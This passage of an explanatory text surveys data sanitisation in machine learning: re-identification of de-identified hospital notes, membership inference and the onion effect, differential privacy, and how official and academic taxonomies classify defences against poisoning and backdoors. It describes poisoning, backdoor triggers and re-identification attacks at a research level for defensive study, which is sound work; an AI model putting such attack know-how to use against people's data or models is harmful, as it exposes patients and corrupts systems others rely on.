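The researchers tried a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that redacts personal identifiers, a program that detects and generalises personal disclosures, and two ways of rewriting text with GPT-4o. In the first, the model sanitises the text and then paraphrases it. In the second, it guesses attributes such as age and occupation, rewrites the text to block those guesses, and repeats this three times. The other data set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with ChatGPT.

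| Treatment | Information recovered, MedQA | Information recovered, WildChat | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Redaction with the Azure tool | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| Generalising disclosures | 45% | 71% | 62% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 47% | 54% | 62% |

The last column shows how well a language model answered the exam questions from the sanitised notes. Without a note, it got 44% right.

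The 74% is a share of information, not of patients. The figure for untouched text was 85%, so the Azure tool lowered the leak by only 11 percentage points. By another measure, it removed 99% of the personal identifiers in MedQA, but that measure used the tool's own detector to find them. The tool is meant to remove identifiers, not symptoms. MedQA's patients are also exam cases rather than real people, and such cases probably contain few names to remove. The identical figure for WildChat, where the text comes from real users, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The three known facts alone gave away only about 20% of a MedQA record, so most of the leak came from the sanitised data.

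Ordinary details can together identify a person because each one reduces the number of people who fit. Suppose Maria's hospital has 200,000 patients and one in 2,000 keeps bees. That leaves 100 people. If one patient in 100 has epilepsy, about one of those beekeepers has it. If one in 200 broke a wrist that year, the expected number of patients who fit all three by chance is 0.005, assuming the facts are unrelated. A note that mentions all three is almost certainly Maria's, even without her name. The hospital can't simply hide the epilepsy and the broken wrist, because medical researchers want to read about them.

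Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on real patients' notes in *Paradox of De-identification*. US rules allow hospitals to share notes after removing 18 categories of identifier. The researchers ran a standard removal program on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to predict six hidden attributes, including sex, borough and the month of the note, from the remaining text. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then looked up patients with the predicted attributes and picked one at random. At best, this identified the right patient for 0.34% of the notes, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by guessing the most common attributes.

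A success rate of 0.34% is low, and the attack assumed access to a database of all the hospital's patients. But the attacker used no other information, and somebody who also knew about the bees would do better. At the same rate, an attacker would identify about 170 patients in a well-known public collection of hospital notes. The diagnosis alone predicted the borough better than chance, though much less well than the whole note did.

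### Deleting the most exposed examples

A model's owner could instead delete records. A model can't reveal a record it wasn't trained on, so deletion protects the people whose records are removed, and the people most at risk are often outliers. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that examples far from the centroid of their class are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether an example was in the training data. The centroid rule used to remove poisoned data would delete the same kind of example.

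Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 images. For each image, they compared how firmly networks trained with and without it favoured one class. To attack a new network, they guessed whether it had trained on an image by checking which of the two groups its output resembled more. They set the cut-off to allow one false alarm per 10,000 images outside the training set. They then deleted the 5,000 images that were easiest to attack, trained new networks on the rest and repeated the attack.

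| Situation | Training images the attack identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 images in training | 1.5% |
| Expected for the other 45,000 if nothing else changed | 0.1% |
| Measured for the 45,000 after deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

Carlini and colleagues had expected the deletion to make the attack succeed one-fifteenth as often. The attack still succeeded about half as often as before, so the deletion was six times less effective than expected. It also left images exposed that had previously been safe.

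This can happen with a support vector machine, a linear classifier closely related to the spam filter with the hinge loss. It places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Those examples are its support vectors, and the other examples don't affect the boundary. Suppose each email is represented by a single number, with ham at 1, 2 and 4 and spam at 7, 10 and 12.

| Training set | Boundary | Boundary without the ham email at 2 |
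|---|---|---|
| All six emails | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After deleting 4 and 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

At first the emails at 4 and 7 set the boundary, so nobody can tell from it whether the email at 2 was in the training set. After the owner deletes those two emails, the email at 2 becomes a support vector, and an attacker who knows the other emails can tell from the boundary that it was in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks, which don't have support vectors in this sense, and ruled out several other explanations. Noise wasn't the cause, because two separate sets of 100,000 networks gave almost identical scores. Nor was the smaller data set, because deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before. They also tested whether a network has a limited capacity for memorising and uses what the deleted outliers free up to memorise other images.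 If so, adding 5,000 strange images from another collection, with random labels, should have protected the remaining images again, but it didn't.

The protection was local. For ten newly exposed images, the attack guessed correctly 71% of the time before the deletion and 90% afterwards. Deleting only 25 well-chosen images for each of the ten raised the rate to 82%. Presumably an unusual picture is hard to detect while similar pictures are in the training set, because the network would treat it much the same even if it hadn't been trained on it. This matters when people ask a company to remove their data. If Maria withdraws her note, another beekeeper's note may become easier to detect, and an attacker could request deletions for that purpose.

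Other researchers have since found the same effect. In a CIFAR-100 experiment in *MIST* (2023), the attack identified 25.7% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 1%. Removing 1,000 vulnerable images should have lowered this to about 20.7%, but it rose to 26.5%. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) reports that removing three successive layers of outliers exposed new examples each time. Accuracy probably also fell for under-represented groups. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, predicts that removing outliers for robustness will make a model memorise new records and leak more about them. If so, the method of Liu and colleagues could weaken privacy, though the prediction about reconstructing training data is inferred from related attacks, not tested by experiment.

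The effect also occurs in language models. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into encyclopedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. They prompted the model 25,000 times, removed every address it produced from the data, trained again from the same starting point and repeated the prompts. The retrained model produced addresses that the first had not. The passages apparently stayed in the data without the addresses, which would make this modification as defined here, so masking may expose other people too. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike random deletion in the image experiments.

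The onion effect has limits. After four rounds, the same prompts extracted no further addresses from Borkar and colleagues' model, though other prompts might have. *Curation Leaks* (2026) studies attacks on systems that use a private data set to choose training data. With one selection method, removing the most vulnerable 5% of the private examples made the attack considerably more successful. Another method showed no onion effect, but removal hardly helped because the leak wasn't confined to a few examples. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) proposes obscuring the vulnerable examples instead of deleting them, in the hope of not exposing the next layer.

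### Limiting what any one example can do

Differential privacy leaves the data alone and restricts the training algorithm $A$. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two data sets that differ by one example, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one example can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean stronger protection.

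To do this, the training program usually limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. An odd email that would have changed the weights a lot can then change them only up to a fixed maximum, and the noise hides whether it had any effect.

The inequality puts a ceiling on membership inference. If $S$ is the set of results that lead the attacker to answer "it was in the training set", the share of training examples identified is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false alarm rate, plus $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$ and the false alarm rate of 0.01% from the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ceilings are:

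| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most training examples any attack can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |

With a privacy budget of 3, the guaranteed maximum rate is lower than the 0.6% that Carlini and colleagues measured after deleting outliers. A budget of 8 guarantees very little, since their attack identified only 1.5% with no defence. Actual attacks may have a much lower success rate than the guarantee allows.

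Neither deletion nor modification provides such a bound. Redaction relies on the defender knowing which details an attacker could use, and deletion depends on scores that change whenever the data set changes. The inequality holds for every data set, whatever else the attacker knows, so it still applies to the remaining examples after someone withdraws theirs.

Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) describe one of the draft's tests in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. The test makes a similar comparison, between what somebody could infer from a release made with a person's records and from one made without them. They point out that differential privacy bounds this difference, while a membership inference attack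 is only an attempt to detect it. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the data is safe or that the attack was weak.

Brännvall and colleagues note that a differential privacy guarantee may cover a single record or everything about a person. If Maria has 20 notes in the data and each has a privacy budget of 0.5, their combined budget could be as high as 10. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. A model that learns how often beekeepers get stung will support the same guess about Maria whether or not it trained on her notes.

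The main cost is accuracy. Rare examples help a model with similar cases, and a limit on every example's influence restricts that help. The training also takes more computation. Xin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the MedQA patient descriptions and had it write new ones, with and without differential privacy:

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly | Coherence, out of 5 |
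|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 48% | 61% | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8% | 41% | 2.0 |

At a privacy budget of 1,024 the formal limit is meaningless, so the fall from 48% to 10% was measured against one attack and is not guaranteed against others. Both private versions were less useful for answering the questions than no note at all, which gave 44%. One note, written with a budget of 3, described a man in good health whose examination "reveals no abnormalities", then reported tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen. Xin and colleagues attribute such results to their training method and expect that better methods may lose less.

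## Where classifications of defences put outlier removal

Five published lists of defences use the term "data sanitisation" or a close variant, but they differ in what it covers.

NIST's classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists training data sanitisation and robust training as two families of defence against poisoning that makes a whole model worse. It describes sanitisation as removing poisoned examples before training, on the grounds that these usually differ from the rest. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, still updates *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures. The *ATLAS* entry on sanitising training data recommends that defenders "remove or remediate" poisoned data.

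The other two lists come from researchers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts more than 70 defences against poisoning into six classes, and defines training data sanitisation as removing potentially harmful examples before training. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) studies image collections that software gathers from the web, and uses "sanitisation" to mean using filtering algorithms to "identify, remove, or revise" poisoned examples.

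| Classification | Place of outlier removal | Does sanitisation include changing examples? | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Training data sanitisation | Not by definition, but they list relabelling there | Robust training, trigger reconstruction, model inspection |
| NSA, CISA and partner agencies | Anomaly detection, overlapping with data sanitisation | Yes, by normalising | Anonymisation, combining several models |
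| MITRE | Sanitising training data, with no mention of outliers | Yes, by "remediating" | Model hardening, input restoration, input detection |
| Cinà and colleagues | Mostly training data sanitisation | Not by definition, but they list relabelling there | Robust training, model inspection and three others |
| Gupta and Passerone | Training data sanitisation | Yes, by "revising" | Model parameter sanitisation, robust training |

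### Definitions that don't fit their examples

Vassilev and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both define sanitisation as removal, but both give the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues as an example, and that method removes no data. This is defensible if "removing the poison" is read loosely, since an email with a corrected label is no longer poisoned. Cinà and colleagues also say that their classes amount to a choice between cleaning the data and modifying the model, and relabelling clearly belongs with cleaning. But a reader who takes the definition literally will underestimate the risk of relabelling, because false alarms do more harm in relabelling than in deletion.

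Cinà and colleagues list another repair method under model sanitisation rather than data sanitisation, even though it changes training examples. The method, by Zhu and colleagues, removes the trigger from poisoned examples and then relabels them. Cinà and colleagues presumably list it there because the defender uses the repaired examples to retrain a model that already has a backdoor.

The classifications also put the same methods in different classes. Vassilev and colleagues count both RONI and activation clustering as training data sanitisation. Cinà and colleagues put RONI under robust training and activation clustering under model inspection, which covers defences that check whether a finished model has a backdoor. The disagreement is surprising because Alina Oprea is an author of both classifications, and Vassilev and colleagues say that the earlier survey inspired theirs.

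Cinà and colleagues have a criterion that could explain where they place RONI. In their scheme, a sanitisation defence needs access to the training data but no control over the training, whereas RONI has to train small filters repeatedly to measure each email's effect. But they apply the criterion inconsistently, since they class spectral signatures as sanitisation although it also requires a trained network. They acknowledge that some defences fit several classes and say that they chose the most suitable one "in terms of writing flow", so their choice shows little about the defence itself.

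NIST's classification, by Vassilev and colleagues, has a similar problem with the strongest-feature method of Khaddaj and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues list the method under trigger reconstruction, which aims to work out what the attacker's trigger looks like. Later in the same discussion, they correctly describe it as a way to identify and remove training examples, which matches their own definition of sanitisation.

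### Overlapping measures in official advice

The NSA, CISA and partner agencies list five measures against attacks on machine learning. Three of them concern the contents of the data:

- Anomaly detection finds suspicious examples and removes them before training.
- Data sanitisation applies "data filtering, sampling, and normalization" to reduce the effect of outliers, noise and poison.
- Data anonymisation keeps sensitive details confidential.

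The other two are securing the training pipeline and combining several models, so that poison which affects one of them can be outvoted.

Anomaly detection and filtering overlap, since a program that discards the emails farthest from the average of their class is doing both. Sampling also deletes examples, but a random sample has about the same share of poisoned examples as the full set. Normalising changes every example without deleting any. A team could therefore follow the advice on sanitisation by rescaling its word counts, but this would not stop the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

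The same document covers related operations under other names. The agencies recommend "data cleansing", which corrects errors, as a remedy for data drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs. They list masking, which replaces personal details with realistic substitutes, as a privacy technique. For wiping disks, they refer readers to NIST's guidelines on media sanitisation.

This matters little to a team that carries out every measure on the list, but more to a company buying a model from a supplier who says the data were sanitised. The agencies suggest that suppliers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work.

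MITRE extends the term to content filtering. Besides removing or remediating poison, it recommends a content policy that would remove material such as explicit or offensive language. C4's blocklist would count as sanitisation under this usage, although its makers were not responding to an attack. MITRE doesn't explain what remediating an example involves, so it could mean anything from correcting a label to redrawing an image. MITRE recommends sanitising before training, and repeatedly if the model keeps learning from new data. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies similarly advise sanitising before every round of training or fine-tuning.

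### No category for removing clean outliers

Liu and colleagues sorted existing defences against adversarial examples into adversarial training, changes to the network or its training, and changes to test inputs. They presented removing training examples, in their case odd-looking digits, as a new direction.

Outlier removal has not become a standard defence against adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that no small change to a particular input can alter the network's answer, but it takes too much computation for large networks. None of the three deletes training examples. Adversarial training adds altered examples to the data, but none of these classifications lists that as sanitisation.

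MITRE has separate entries for hardening a model, restoring inputs and detecting adversarial inputs. The second half of Liu and colleagues' method compares the answers of two models, so it fits the detection entry, whose suggested techniques include auxiliary models and consistency checks. The first half fits none of the three well. The closest is model hardening, which covers training models to withstand adversarial examples, but the techniques named there are adversarial training, robust architectures, distillation and certified methods.

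How a classification labels input restoration depends on when it is applied. MITRE lists denoising, compression and reconstruction as ways to clean an input before a trained model classifies it. PureGen and JPEG compression do the same to training images, which would count as remediating training data. Cinà and colleagues use "sanitisation" for both stages, with "training data sanitisation" before the model is deployed and "test data sanitisation" afterwards. Some of their test-time methods reject a suspicious input and others remove the trigger from it, so the choice between deleting and modifying also arises at test time.

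### A trimmed loss

A trimmed loss is hard to classify because it deletes examples in effect but leaves the data set alone. Instead of averaging the loss over all $n$ training examples, the training program counts only the $h$ smallest losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{|S| = h}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples included in the sum. One way to minimise the sum is to alternate between training a model on the current $S$ and refilling $S$ with the $h$ examples that the new model fits best. Neither step can increase the sum, so the process eventually settles, though not always on the best possible set.

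Suppose nine honest people in the commuting survey answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 kilometres, and two false answers are 18 and 62. The model is a single number, the loss is the squared distance from it, and $h = 9$, so the program ignores two answers in each round. The program starts from the mean of all eleven answers.

| Round | Mean at the start | Two worst-fitting answers | Mean of the other nine |
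|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.73 | 62 and 2 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 62 and 18 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 62 and 18 | 4.22 |

If a defender had deleted the two most distant answers only once, they would have removed an honest answer of 2, kept the false answer of 18 and got a mean of 6.00. The trimmed loss method restores the 2 in its second round.

The final result, 4.22, is exactly what the defender would get by deleting 18 and 62 before training. Vassilev and colleagues still list trimmed losses under robust training, because the defender modifies the training algorithm. The training-loss rule that Koh and colleagues tested amounts to one round of trimming, and they call it data sanitisation. In this case, the category depends on whether the defender drops the examples once or the training program repeatedly chooses which to drop.

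The choice of category makes no difference to resisting poisoning, but it matters for privacy because ignored examples, like those given zero weight, are still in the dataset.

### Gradient shaping

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for what different poisoning attacks have in common. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger in magnitude than those of clean examples and to point in different directions from them.

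One experiment added 100 poisoned images to 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats. Each poisoned image showed a dress with a coat faintly overlaid and was labelled "dress". During training, the poisoned images produced larger gradients than the clean ones. The gap was wider when a network that had already learned the clean pictures was retrained with such images added, because the clean pictures then produced only small gradients.

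They concluded that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce the differences in direction, which they call gradient shaping. To test the idea, they borrowed the training method used for differential privacy, which shortens any gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$g_i \ \to\ g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}\right)$$

Suppose 99 clean emails each push a spam filter's weights by one unit in the same direction, and one poisoned email pushes them 50 units the other way. The net push is 49 units. Limiting each email to one unit raises it to 98, and deleting the poisoned email raises it to 99. In this arithmetic, deleting an email is the extreme case of limiting its gradient, with the limit set to zero.

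Hong and colleagues contrast gradient shaping with data sanitisation. They argue that a defence should not rely on finding and removing malicious examples, because detection requires assumptions about the attack. Gradient shaping applies the same limit to every example, so the defender never has to decide which ones are malicious.

The method halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. When attackers could add several images, it raised the number they needed to succeed. These benefits appeared even with settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. But the method did little against a stronger attack from Steinhardt and colleagues, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic.

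Cinà and colleagues list work on gradient shaping under robust training, which fits because the method leaves the data set unchanged. Gupta and Passerone, following an earlier survey, list it as an example of training data filtering. That is hard to justify, because gradient shaping removes no data. Gradient shaping can also fall into more than one category when defences are classified by purpose. Vassilev and colleagues discuss differential privacy both as a protection against membership inference and as a possible defence against targeted poisoning.

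### Four questions for any defence

The disagreements mostly arise because each category combines several properties of a defence. Four questions separate them:

1. What does the defence change: whole examples, parts of examples, the training procedure, the finished model or the inputs it receives?
2. When does it make the change?
3. What evidence does it use to choose what to change?
4. Which threat is it meant to stop?

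The table gives the answers for five methods that the lists classify inconsistently or leave out.

| Method | What it changes | When | Evidence | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Deletes whole emails | Before the main training | More errors on other emails after training on this one | Poisoning that makes the filter worse |
| Activation clustering | Deletes whole examples | After a first training, before a second | Two separate groups in the network's activations | Backdoors |
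| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Changes labels | Before training | The majority label of similar examples | Flipped labels |
| Self sanitisation | Deletes whole images | After a first training, before a second | A network's low confidence in the given label | Adversarial examples |
| Redacting hospital notes | Masks parts of the text | Before release or training | Names, dates and other known identifiers | Exposure of patients |

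The first question has the same answer for RONI and activation clustering, although Cinà and colleagues put them in different classes and put neither under sanitisation.

Self sanitisation and the training-loss rule have nearly the same answers to the first three questions, and only the threat differs.

The third answer suggests that an attacker might respond by changing evidence that comes from the data, such as the majority label among neighbours, or by looking for clues that a fixed list of identifiers leaves out.

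*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) bases its classification on something like the fourth question, sorting attacks by direction. Poisoning goes from data to model, while membership inference goes from model to data. This separates two dangers that the word "sanitisation" covers. But direction alone doesn't show whether cleaning the training data can stop an attack. Wang and Luan also count jailbreaks, prompts that get a finished model to ignore its safety rules, as attacks from data to model, and cleaning before training can't remove a prompt written afterwards. They also cite work showing that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, so a defence that removes poison might protect privacy as well.

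Even when a paper names the threat it addresses, the attacks used in its tests are worth checking. Gupta and Passerone built a detector for poisoned images by training classifiers on up to half of a set of 500 ordinary and 500 altered pictures. The best version told the remaining pictures apart without error. But they altered the pictures with a standard method for making adversarial examples, and the two other attacks they tried also produce adversarial examples. The result shows that the detector recognises such alterations, and is little evidence about a flipped label or a cat in a hat, which involve no such alteration.

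These questions also make it easier to place trimmed losses and augmentation. A trimmed loss changes the training procedure during training, based on each example's loss. Mixup changes inputs and labels during training, but only in temporary copies. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies make a similar distinction in their advice on storage. If an engineer permanently crops, flips or resizes an image, they recommend saving the result as a new entry with a record of the change. Later users can then see what the engineer did to each image, regardless of what the engineer called it.
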